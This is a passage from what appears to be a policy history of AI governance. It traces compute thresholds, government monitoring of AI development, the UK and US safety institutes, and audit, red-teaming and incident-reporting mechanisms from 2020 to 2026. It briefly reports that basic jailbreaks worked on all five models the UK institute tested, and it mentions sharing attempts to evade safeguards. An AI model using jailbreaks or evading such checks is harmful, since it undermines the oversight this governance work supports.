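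Developers can improve a model after its main training run, called pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. A model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while its official compute total hardly changed.

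They nevertheless recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that later compute was small, and hard to track because many companies fine-tune the same model. They also expected the largest models to stay ahead, since the same techniques improve those too. A regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future techniques. Lowering the American threshold by this margin would have produced the European one.

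That advice suited 2024 better than it does 2026. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved with more reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training rewards the successful ones. Developers have since used much more compute for this stage. A law can account for this by adding the compute from later training stages to the total, as the European Act's preamble suggests and SB 53 requires.

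Compute that a model uses while answering is harder to include. o1 also did better when it had longer to reason before replying. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of GPT-3's size needs roughly 3.5 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. Its training compute is the same in both cases, but it may solve problems with the longer reasoning that it cannot solve with the shorter. Its capability therefore depends partly on how much a user is willing to spend, which no regulator can know before release. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists this trend among the reasons why models below a threshold may come to merit inclusion. Another is distillation, in which a model is cheaply trained to imitate a larger model's answers, as Alpaca was.

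Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself would then determine the safeguards. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a full risk assessment. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so a government could set a threshold just above GPT-4's training compute and test every model beyond it.

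Using the threshold as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because those models need no further scrutiny once they pass the tests. It does much less to catch dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody examines them. Regulators therefore need another way to select models for review. Toner and Fist suggested adding criteria such as benchmark scores, development cost or the number of users, and the European Commission's power to designate smaller models serves this purpose. Biden's order let the Commerce Department redefine which models were covered, but that power ended when the order was revoked.

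The biological threshold has the weakest justification of the American figures. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense, because researchers know little about scaling laws in biology and data quality matters more there. Specialised biological tools also need so little compute that a low threshold could cover many laboratories.

The reasons for measuring compute are *restated*, since the growth figures, the scaling laws and Heim's case for governing compute were public by 2022. The cluster threshold is *extended* from export rules on fast computers. The legal duty that begins at a fixed number of training operations is *new* unless an older paper proposing it turns up, because every such proposal that Heim and Koessler cite dates from 2023 or later. The improvisation view is stronger on the number itself. Supporters of the threshold offered 10^26 as an example, and officials defended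 it by pointing out which models it would not cover.

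## Government monitoring of AI development

A compute threshold is useful only if officials can find out who has crossed it. In 2021 governments still learned about AI largely by calling experts together when a problem came up. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) thought this was too slow and proposed that governments collect data on AI continuously, as they do on inflation and road traffic. Jess Whittlestone, who had co-written the 2019 advice on synthetic media, was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jack Clark had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI and had since co-founded Anthropic.

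### What to measure

Facial recognition, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms had caught governments off guard, although researchers had been working on the underlying techniques for well over a decade. Much of the evidence was public, but Whittlestone and Clark complained that governments did not compile it systematically.

"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" distinguishes measurement from monitoring. Measuring something means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about it, and monitoring means measuring it repeatedly to detect changes. A single test of a facial recognition product for racial bias is a measurement. The result can soon go out of date because companies keep updating their products with new data, so a government that wants to enforce a rule about bias has to repeat the test. Officials who monitor several things can also compare trends. If AI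 tools for cyberattack were improving much faster than tools for defence, officials could put more money into defence.

The proposal covers four kinds of information:

- **Deployed systems.** Governments would test products for bias, reliability and dangerous uses. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades had found that commercial facial recognition worked less consistently for some genders and skin types. The next year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred such systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of results like these.
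- **Research progress.** Officials would count papers and follow scores on standard tests. They could also compare a vision system's score on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images, with its score on deliberately harder versions, to see whether reliability was keeping up with ability.
- **Maturity in particular fields.** A government might follow AI for medical diagnosis because it has useful health data, or AI for recognising voices because of the security implications.
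- **Inputs.** Officials would track who holds the talent, data and computing power, to learn which companies they might need to regulate.

The last item comes closest to the 2023 proposals. Whittlestone and Clark cited the scaling laws for language models and suggested that a government could learn early who was likely to build highly capable systems by monitoring where developers use large amounts of compute. Officials would get much of this information by reading published papers and estimating the compute used for each result.

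Governments could pay for tests where no good ones existed, as in robotics. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held an annual competition to see how well robots could pick items off shelves. Whittlestone and Clark believed Amazon dropped it because progress was slower than the company had hoped. A company can reasonably stop measuring progress for that reason, but a government worried about jobs or weapons still needs to know how capable robots are.

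They thought the scheme could easily fail by producing a measurement office that policymakers ignored. They therefore recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a question officials already had. One pilot would record harm caused by AI across a country. Others would run competitions to find flaws in widely used vision systems, track which jobs AI was doing, or identify who was missing from common datasets. The cheapest version would give existing teams more money, and the most ambitious would create a new government department.

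The paper also predicts that if governments did nothing, companies would release harmful systems that governments lacked the tools to deal with. Officials' knowledge would fall further behind the companies', and unpleasant surprises would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Private interests would pay for measurement that suited them.

### Earlier attempts to keep count

Clark had already helped create the AI Index, an annual Stanford report that compiles figures on AI research, investment and policy. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), an interview with three of the Index's creators, he compared AI to a car industry that had never agreed on horsepower as a unit, in which one company advertises 100,000 "foxpower" and another 700,000 "flypower". Ray Perrault, another of the creators, pointed out that it is hard even to decide what counts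 as AI. A self-driving car depends on AI, but AI is a small part of the cost of building one, so counting the whole car as AI investment makes the figure far too high.

Clark also warned against relying on a single score, because a facial recognition system can do well on average but very badly on one group of people. These problems help explain why so much of the 2021 paper is about creating better tests.

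Whittlestone and Clark used the Index's data, for example to show that computer vision accounted for 31.7% of AI preprints in 2020. They still thought governments should monitor AI development themselves, because universities and think tanks can't see everything a government can and their projects may not last. Other precursors included OpenAI's 2018 estimates of training compute and a database of AI incidents that the Partnership on AI launched in 2020.

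In *Information Markets and AI Development*, Clark (2023) later proposed "technical observatories" to connect this sort of measurement with what regulators need. The chapter is a borderline case of pre-2023 work because it appeared in an academic book in January 2023, though Clark very probably wrote it before ChatGPT's release.

### No privileged access

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark imagined that governments would study what was on the market, seeing only what an ordinary customer could see, and "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information". This limit makes their proposal very different from those of 2023.

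OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For about seven months, a government that kept to the footnote would have had no access to the most capable language model OpenAI had built. The release would not have helped much either, because OpenAI's technical report left out the model's size, its training compute and how the company had put together the data. The 2021 method depended on developers publishing such details, which they were starting to withhold.

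The main text is slightly less strict than the footnote. Whittlestone and Clark allow that companies might privately share confidential information with governments about emerging security threats, and they mention that officials could have audited facial recognition before its deployment. But they develop neither idea, and none of the pilot projects involves an unreleased model.

The paper gives no reason for the limit. One plausible explanation is that it suited Clark's company, which would have been among those monitored. Another is that it made the proposal much easier to adopt, since a government can read papers and buy products without passing a law.

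### What the 2023 texts asked for

Less than two years later Whittlestone, now writing with Mulani, asked for far more in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published on 16 June 2023. Leading developers would send the British government a "training run report" on each new model above some level of compute or general ability. The report would list the model's intended uses, the tests its developer had run (including tests for skills such as cyberattack and weapon design) and the results. It would also give the total compute and the number, type and location of the chips. Developers would send a first version, ideally a month before training began, and update it until after release.

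That same week, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the British government early access to their models. Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone welcomed this but thought access alone would not be enough. The government could not yet run some of the tests that developers ran, questioning a model does not reveal how much compute was used to train it, and access to a finished model comes too late to warn the government before training. They estimated the scheme would need only a policy manager and two technical experts.

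They kept the scheme voluntary. A company might avoid looking for dangers if it expected the government to use the results against it, so they suggested promises about how officials would use the information, and perhaps protection from liability. Any reporting scheme faces this problem. The alternative is to require companies to test for dangers as well as report the results, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed three weeks later.

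The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect people and society, published *Keeping an eye on AI* in July 2023 with support from a government research programme. The report builds on Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper. It uses their definitions of measurement and monitoring, repeats their comparisons with inflation and COVID-19 statistics, and gives the same warning about hasty legislation. According to its first footnote, the researchers consulted the 2021 paper in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release. The report's agreement with that paper therefore does not count as independent support.

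Several organisations were already monitoring AI, but each left gaps. Epoch's database covered more than 500 models but relied on what developers published, so it missed unreleased ones. The AI Incident Database drew on news stories and users' reports, which are more likely to cover spectacular failures than small, common ones. The European Commission's AI Watch concentrated on Europe, and its dashboards did not use live data. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that a government could fill many of these gaps because it can compel companies to answer.

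The institute suggested that Britain could require standard reports on models and their training compute, and make cloud companies collect documents from customers who train models. It proposed immediate pilots of a national record of AI harms, regular figures on compute use, and a request that developers give notice of large training runs. It accepted that some details, such as those that would help criminals, should not be public, but argued that an elected government has the legitimacy to decide what information is hazardous and what the government needs to know.

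Anderljung and colleagues thought regulators might need powers to demand information and inspect sites, in addition to disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To protect companies' secrets, they advised collecting only what is clearly necessary and showing it to few people. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information*, submitted to the White House, also called for more visibility into frontier development.

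| Proposal | What officials would see | From when | Company's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021 | Published research and products on sale | Publication or release | None |
| Mulani and Whittlestone, June 2023 | Compute, test results and eventually the model | Ideally a month before training | Voluntary |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, July 2023 | Notice of large runs, standard data on models and compute | Before training | Voluntary at first, with legal duties possible |
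| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Disclosures, audits and possibly site inspections | During development | Voluntary or compulsory |

### A citation that carries too much

Anderljung and colleagues cite the 2021 paper twice. The first citation supports the idea that regulators, or third parties acting for them, could audit AI companies against established frameworks for safety and risk management. The audits that Whittlestone and Clark discuss are tests of products, such as NIST's work on facial recognition. Those tests need the software and a set of photographs, whereas auditing a company's risk management requires reading its internal documents and questioning its staff, which the footnote seems to rule out. Whittlestone and Clark also expected that in most cases someone other than governments would check whether systems complied with the European AI law proposed in 2021.

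The second citation comes in the discussion of licences. Anderljung and colleagues write that a regulator with power to oversee development would see more, and that the rules could then adapt more quickly. The 2021 paper supports the second point, since its main argument is that better information helps governments keep up, but it does not support giving a regulator power over development.

Whittlestone also co-wrote the white paper, so a misreading is unlikely, and the citations were probably just imprecise. They make the 2023 proposal look better prepared than it was, because a reader who sees a 2021 reference beside a demand for audits could assume that somebody had worked out the audits in 2021. Anderljung and colleagues treat compulsory disclosure separately, and refer instead to American securities law, which has made companies publish financial information since 1934.

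### The British and American institutes

The British government announced an initial £100 million for an expert taskforce on foundation models in April 2023. Its stated purpose was to help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI, which is closer to industrial policy than to monitoring. Ian Hogarth, an investor who co-wrote one of the annual AI surveys in the Ada Lovelace Institute's list, became chair in June. By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to test models for dangerous abilities. In November it became the AI Safety Institute.

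The government's founding paper gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research and sharing information. The institute was not to be a regulator. In May 2024 it published results for five unnamed language models. Several answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. They could solve simple cybersecurity problems meant for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. Basic jailbreaks worked on all five models.

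The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week of November 2023 and put it inside NIST, the agency whose tests Whittlestone and Clark had cited as a model. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the two institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The 2021 footnote had ruled out this kind of monitoring, to which the companies had now consented.

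Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups, connects the 2021 paper with the British events. He interviewed Whittlestone and Clark about the paper on his podcast in 2021, and they thank him in it for comments on drafts. He therefore already knew the case for monitoring when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chose him in 2023 as one of two representatives to prepare the Bletchley summit, where Britain launched its institute.

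This connection makes it plausible that the paper influenced the institute, but shows very little about how much. Clifford could have heard similar arguments from many people by then, and the 2021 proposal did not include the institute's most distinctive activity, testing unreleased models. Whittlestone also had other ways to reach officials. She submitted evidence to a government review of computing in 2022, and she and Mulani interviewed civil servants in several departments for their 2023 proposal. A record of what Clifford or those civil servants recommended, and why, would be much better evidence than the interview.

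### New names and new powers

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although bias in ordinary products had been the 2021 paper's most detailed example. The institute now tracks security-related abilities in much the way Whittlestone and Clark suggested. In 2026 it found that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Policymakers can use such figures to estimate how long defenders have to prepare.

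Governments have made less progress in monitoring everyday uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute has observed that they mostly do not know whether courts or utility companies in their own country use AI. Finding out does not require access to a secret model, so this should have been one of the easier parts of the 2021 plan.

The British institute still depends on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model. They cite a September 2026 *Politico* report that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt Britain's main source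 of information and Britain would have no legal recourse.

The American body has changed more. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff, who work in an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Whittlestone and Clark gave governments a central role partly because they worried that companies would skew the measurements in their own favor. Their 2021 paper barely considered that a government may also want a particular result, for instance when it is promoting a national industry.

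NIST has also moved closer to the original idea. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Keeping the data private should help with a problem the Ada Lovelace Institute had pointed out, that questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Much less is public about how models are tested before release in the United States. The White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

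The European Union has the most extensive legal powers to monitor AI development. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

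This is the opposite of the 2021 footnote, since officials can now demand to see what customers cannot. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Officials might therefore still be unable to inspect a model like GPT-4 during the seven months before its release, depending on how the Commission and the courts read the exemption. In August 2026, *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, still called for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. In the United States, Biden's requirement that developers report large training runs had lapsed with the executive order.

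### How the prediction turned out

Whittlestone and Clark were right that governments would be surprised. By June 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone were describing a "hasty and panicked approach to policymaking" after the launch of ChatGPT. Whittlestone had an interest in seeing the prediction come true, but the British taskforce's timeline also supports it. The taskforce went from an announcement about building AI to testing for catastrophic risks in about five months. Whittlestone and Clark were also right that companies would come to know more than governments, as the GPT-4 report showed.

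The prediction of hurried lawmaking was less accurate. Britain passed no AI law in 2023. The United States acted quickly, but through an executive order that relied on an old statute. The European Act was proposed in April 2021, before the paper came out, although negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models late. The measures that governments rushed out were mostly policies, institutions and voluntary promises, which are easier to correct or abandon than statutes.

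The forecast about private measurement was partly right. Companies, investors and charities did much of the early measurement, and developers still run many of the tests of their own models. But the two governments founded public institutes within 27 months of the paper, so the gap was short. The prediction as a whole is also hard to prove wrong, because it was only that "some version" of these outcomes would occur over "the coming years".

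Under the 2021 scheme, a competent monitoring team could have told ministers by 2022 that much better language models were probably coming, because GPT-3 had been on sale since 2020 and the scaling laws were public. The team could not have told them that OpenAI had already trained one, so the scheme might not have entirely prevented the surprise. Warning of the general trend would still have been useful, and it would have cost very little.

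The 2023 texts *restate* the case for government monitoring, and the Ada Lovelace Institute took even its definitions from 2021. The institutes *extend* a suggestion by Whittlestone and Clark, who proposed a dedicated team or department but not one that tests unreleased models. Compulsory reports on training runs *extend* their idea of tracking compute through published papers. Government testing of a model before its release is *new*, at least as a worked-out proposal. The preparation view explains why governments wanted information in 2023, but the means of getting it from inside companies were largely developed that year.

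## Mechanisms for checking developers' claims

Governments learn much of what they know about unreleased models from the companies that build them. A developer may report that its staff tested a model for two months, or that the training data contained no medical records, but officials usually cannot tell whether this is true. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed ten ways to make such claims easier to check.

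The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and had 59 authors, seven of whom later co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation". More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by 2020, but principles are not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. Brundage and colleagues compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, institutions and engineering norms behind every flight, rather than because of its publicity about safety.

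*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likely truth people can assess with evidence and arguments. For example, "Our system's error rate differs by less than one percentage point between men and women on this test" qualifies, but "Our system is safe" barely does. Rival developers need such claims as much as the public does, because a company that cannot tell whether its competitors are being careful has a reason to cut corners.

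### The ten mechanisms

Four of the mechanisms concern institutions. The most ambitious is the third-party audit, in which an independent auditor uses information that the company keeps from the public to check whether its claims about safety, security, privacy or fairness are accurate. The auditor might be a private firm or a public body with the power to punish. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also describes a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcome it wants and private organisations compete to provide the detailed oversight. In 2020 nobody had established methods for auditing AI systems or settled who would pay, so the recommendation was only that a task force study how to conduct and fund audits.

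Brundage and colleagues also wanted developers to red-team their own systems and share methods through a professional community that smaller companies could use. Few developers had the necessary expertise, and best practices were at an early stage. A close community also risked settling on the same techniques and feeling falsely secure where those techniques did not work.

Bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Software companies already used them for security bugs, and Brundage and colleagues proposed extending them to bias and safety problems. A developer would have to decide how much to pay for each kind of flaw, who would judge the reports and when to publish them. Some flaws might have no fix, but Brundage and colleagues thought a bounty could still be worth paying because users benefit from knowing about a flaw.

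Companies have an incentive not to share incidents, because a company that publishes a case in which its system caused harm, or could have, bears all the embarrassment while everyone else learns from it. The proposed solution was a neutral organisation that would collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. The Partnership on AI's existing database relied on public information, so it missed incidents that companies had kept private. Even regular reports would not prove that a company had disclosed every incident.

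High-precision compute measurement could help an auditor notice when a company's account of its computing is incomplete. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and usually runs them at 40% of that speed. In 90 days they would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the company says that its only large project used 2 × 10^25, the auditor can ask what the remaining operations, roughly a third of the total, were used for.

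The method needed a standard way of counting compute, which did not exist. An 8-bit operation requires less hardware than a 64-bit one, and a project that starts from an existing model benefits from the compute someone else used to build it. Brundage and colleagues asked one or more laboratories to account for the compute used in a single project in great detail, but did not advocate requiring every laboratory to do so.

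The other five mechanisms concern software and hardware:

- **Audit trails.** Developers would log the steps in designing, training and running a system, much as a flight recorder logs a flight. Standards for such logs existed in nuclear power but not in AI.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers would work out how a model reaches its answers. They had not agreed on what the word meant, and a neat but wrong explanation could create trust that the system did not deserve.
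- **Privacy-preserving machine learning.** Several techniques let people use data without exposing it. Common standards were missing, and most developers lacked the skills.
- **Secure hardware.** A protected area of a chip, called a secure enclave, can keep data and models safe even from someone who has broken into the rest of the computer. Ordinary processors had enclaves, but specialised AI chips did not.
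- **Computing power for academics.** Governments would pay for it so that researchers with no financial interest could test companies' claims.

A survey can illustrate differential privacy, one of the privacy techniques. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and the others toss again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. But if a fraction *p* of people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4, so a result of 40% implies that the true figure is about 30%. A developer can similarly add statistical noise to training so that the model learns patterns in the data without revealing any individual's record.

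Brundage and colleagues did not think the mechanisms they listed would be enough, even together. Narrow claims are the easiest to check, but the public mostly cares about broad ones, such as whether a system is safe. People may not bother to check a claim, and a developer may face no consequences for a false one if the people it harms have little political power. They concluded that regulation would have to make developers provide evidence.

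### Auditing without permission

Other researchers were already auditing AI products, often without the makers' consent. Gender Shades, a 2018 study of facial recognition, named the three companies whose products it tested. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested those companies and added two others, Amazon and Kairos, to see whether naming the first three had made any difference. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the original three companies. It was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. Five companies are a small sample, and the first three might have improved anyway, but the contrast suggests that publicly naming companies leads them to improve their products.

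Related work developed forms of documentation that auditors could use. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which record how and why a dataset's creators assembled it and what it is suitable for. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people.

Raji, Gebru and Mitchell also co-wrote *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which sets out how a company's own staff could audit a product before its launch. The staff would define the audit's scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the product and consider whether the risks were acceptable. Internal auditors can see training data that outsiders cannot, and they can raise the alarm before a product harms anyone, but they work for the company they are auditing. Within about a year of the paper's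 publication, Gebru and Mitchell had left Google after a dispute over another paper, on the risks of large language models. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that it had dismissed Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct.

By 2022 Raji doubted that internal audits could be relied on so heavily. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) complain that most American proposals relied on audits that companies would commission, pay for and control. Such audits tend to cover what is easy to measure or what worries customers. For instance, a company that makes policing software listens more to the police who use it than to the people they stop.

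Public bodies had failed too. Before Gender Shades, NIST regularly tested facial recognition without measuring differences between demographic groups, so for years it missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

Raji and colleagues then looked at audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. Every audit system they surveyed gave auditors some access to confidential information, whereas outside auditors of AI had struggled to get such access. The systems differed in what the auditor examined, who chose and paid the auditor, how the profession set its standards, and what had to follow a bad result. Raji and colleagues concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI companies to account unless somebody settled these details.

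The two traditions overlap, since Brundage and colleagues also worried about bias and cite Raji's work on internal audits. But they mainly wanted to help willing developers earn the trust of competitors and the public, and they included risks from accidents and attackers. The algorithmic auditors wanted to expose harm to people who had often never chosen to use the product, such as job applicants, tenants and criminal defendants, and their audits could begin without the developer making a claim.

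A company's claim can be true and still leave out a larger problem. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised 100% accuracy across all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces, which had led to lawsuits in several places. An auditor who checks only a company's own claims would miss such a problem.

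### Three layers of audit

*Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), by Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett and colleagues, brought the two approaches closer together. It proposed three connected layers of auditing. A governance audit examines the company, including how it manages risk and who is responsible for decisions. A model audit tests the language model after its initial training but before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as a tool for screening job applicants, and tracks its effects over time.

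The layers depend on one another because a language model has no single purpose. Auditors of a model cannot predict every product that customers will build with it, and auditors of an application cannot easily trace a fault back to the model's original training. Auditors at each layer would therefore use the results from the others.

The paper is a borderline case of pre-ChatGPT work because it appeared in February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT. Work on it probably began before the release, though the date alone does not prove this. Schuett also co-wrote the July white paper, which cites the audit scheme. Even without this paper, the papers from 2020 and 2022 are evidence that the idea of outside audits predates ChatGPT.

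### What the 2023 texts adopted

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, 2023), set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team their models internally and externally, share information, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who find flaws. They also promised to provide ways to identify AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on their models, research social risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

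Where the commitments refer to particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than anything already released. GPT-4 was therefore outside them.

The British equivalent, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), appeared on 27 October, just before the Bletchley summit. It lists many practices that leading developers could adopt but requires none of them. On the same day, several companies published their own safety policies at the government's request, as the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes.

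In the table below, "changed" means that a 2023 text assigns the mechanism to a different party, allows it to become compulsory, or uses it in a substantially different way.

| Mechanism from 2020 | Company commitments (July) | White paper (July) | British guide (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Absent | Changed: a regulator could require them | Taken up |
| Red teaming | Taken up | Taken up | Taken up |
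| Bounties | Taken up | Absent | Changed: a general process for reporting flaws |
| Incident sharing | Changed: sharing of risks and attempts to evade safeguards | Changed: reports of serious accidents could be compulsory | Changed: reports go to government |
| Audit trails | Absent | Changed: documents on how developers built the model | Changed: logs of inputs, mainly for security |
| Interpretability | Taken up | Taken up | Taken up |
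| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Absent | Changed: tests that protect developers' secrets | Changed: safe access to company data for outsiders |
| Secure hardware | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Compute measurement | Absent | Changed: helps decide which models to regulate | Changed: developers report planned compute |
| Computing power for academics | Absent | Taken up | Changed: companies could provide it |

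The companies promised red teaming, bounties and interpretability research, all of which they can organise themselves, and they can choose which outside experts to invite. They did not promise by name any audits, audit trails or compute records, which would make it easier for somebody else to catch a false statement. The commitments are themselves claims about future conduct, but the text names nobody to check them. A more charitable explanation for these gaps is that a short voluntary agreement could hardly set up an audit system, and the White House described it as a first step towards binding rules.

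The white paper's proposed standards do not include bounties, and the UK Government gave reasons for caution about them. It is hard to specify in advance what counts as a flaw, and a developer may have no fix for one that is found. By 2023 neither problem had a general solution.

None of the three texts mentions secure hardware, probably because chip makers would have to design it and the texts mostly addressed AI developers. They treat the protection of weights as a matter of cybersecurity and staff access. The idea of secure hardware continued in separate work on verifying what chips have been used to train.

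The white paper gave outside audits the most attention. Anderljung and colleagues wanted auditors to report their results publicly or to a regulator, and to be able to assess updates quickly. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98% at least somewhat agreed that leading laboratories should have third-party model audits and red teaming, and 87% supported audits of the companies' governance.

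They also cite *Outsider Oversight*, but their conditions for a good audit omit one of its main concerns, who selects and pays the auditor. An expert with plenty of time and access may still hesitate to upset a client. The British guide at least recommends arrangements that minimise conflicts of interest, but does not specify them. It also calls the market for third-party audits "nascent", three and a half years after Brundage and colleagues asked for a task force.

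The guide is more specific about incidents. Developers would tell the government about security breaches and any case where an AI system caused substantial harm or came close to it, even if the company had not released the system. A report could describe the models involved, the people affected and how the company might have avoided the incident. The 2020 proposal had relied on anonymity to persuade companies to take part. The British version offers less anonymity because a government needs to know which company had the incident.

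The guide also addresses together the harms that the two traditions had emphasised. It suggests that developers and outside experts audit training data for information about making weapons and, in the same audit, for bias, private details and child abuse material.

### Audits and reports in practice

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about half the available points. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero shows that outsiders still could not tell, two years later, whether a company had kept that promise, since it might have excellent security that it had not disclosed.

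Compulsory audits can be poorly enforced. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The result is more discouraging because hiring tools are much simpler than frontier models.

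Outside testing of frontier models has become common, but it is often brief, and companies still control much of the testers' access. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits. Its successor, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. The European code of practice generally calls for independent evaluation of models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

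Several jurisdictions now legally require incident reporting. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The European code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

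These laws are too recent for anyone to know whether companies report honestly. California keeps the individual reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. This kind of rule also largely excludes the harms that first motivated algorithmic auditing. SB 53 defines incidents in terms of catastrophic risk, death and injury, so a model that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants would not count.

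Employees are one of the few checks on a company that hides an incident. Brundage and colleagues had called safe channels for staff concerns a key foundation, though they did not include them among their ten mechanisms. The white paper suggested legal protection for people who go to the authorities. The need for such measures became obvious in May 2024, when journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

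SB 53 now forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on general employment law. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. How well such protection works is hard to measure, because a successful anonymous report may never become public.

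The 2023 texts *restate* red teaming, bounties, interpretability research and computing power for academics. They *extend* audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and compute reporting by addressing them to regulators or suggesting they become compulsory. None of the ten mechanisms was *new* in 2023, and the algorithmic auditors had tested some of the ideas on real products. The evidence therefore strongly supports the preparation view on the choice of tools, but supports it less on how to use them, because the 2020 report mostly recommended pilots and further research, and the 2023 texts still left open who would choose the auditors, pay them and act on their findings.

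## Licensing, certification and international agencies

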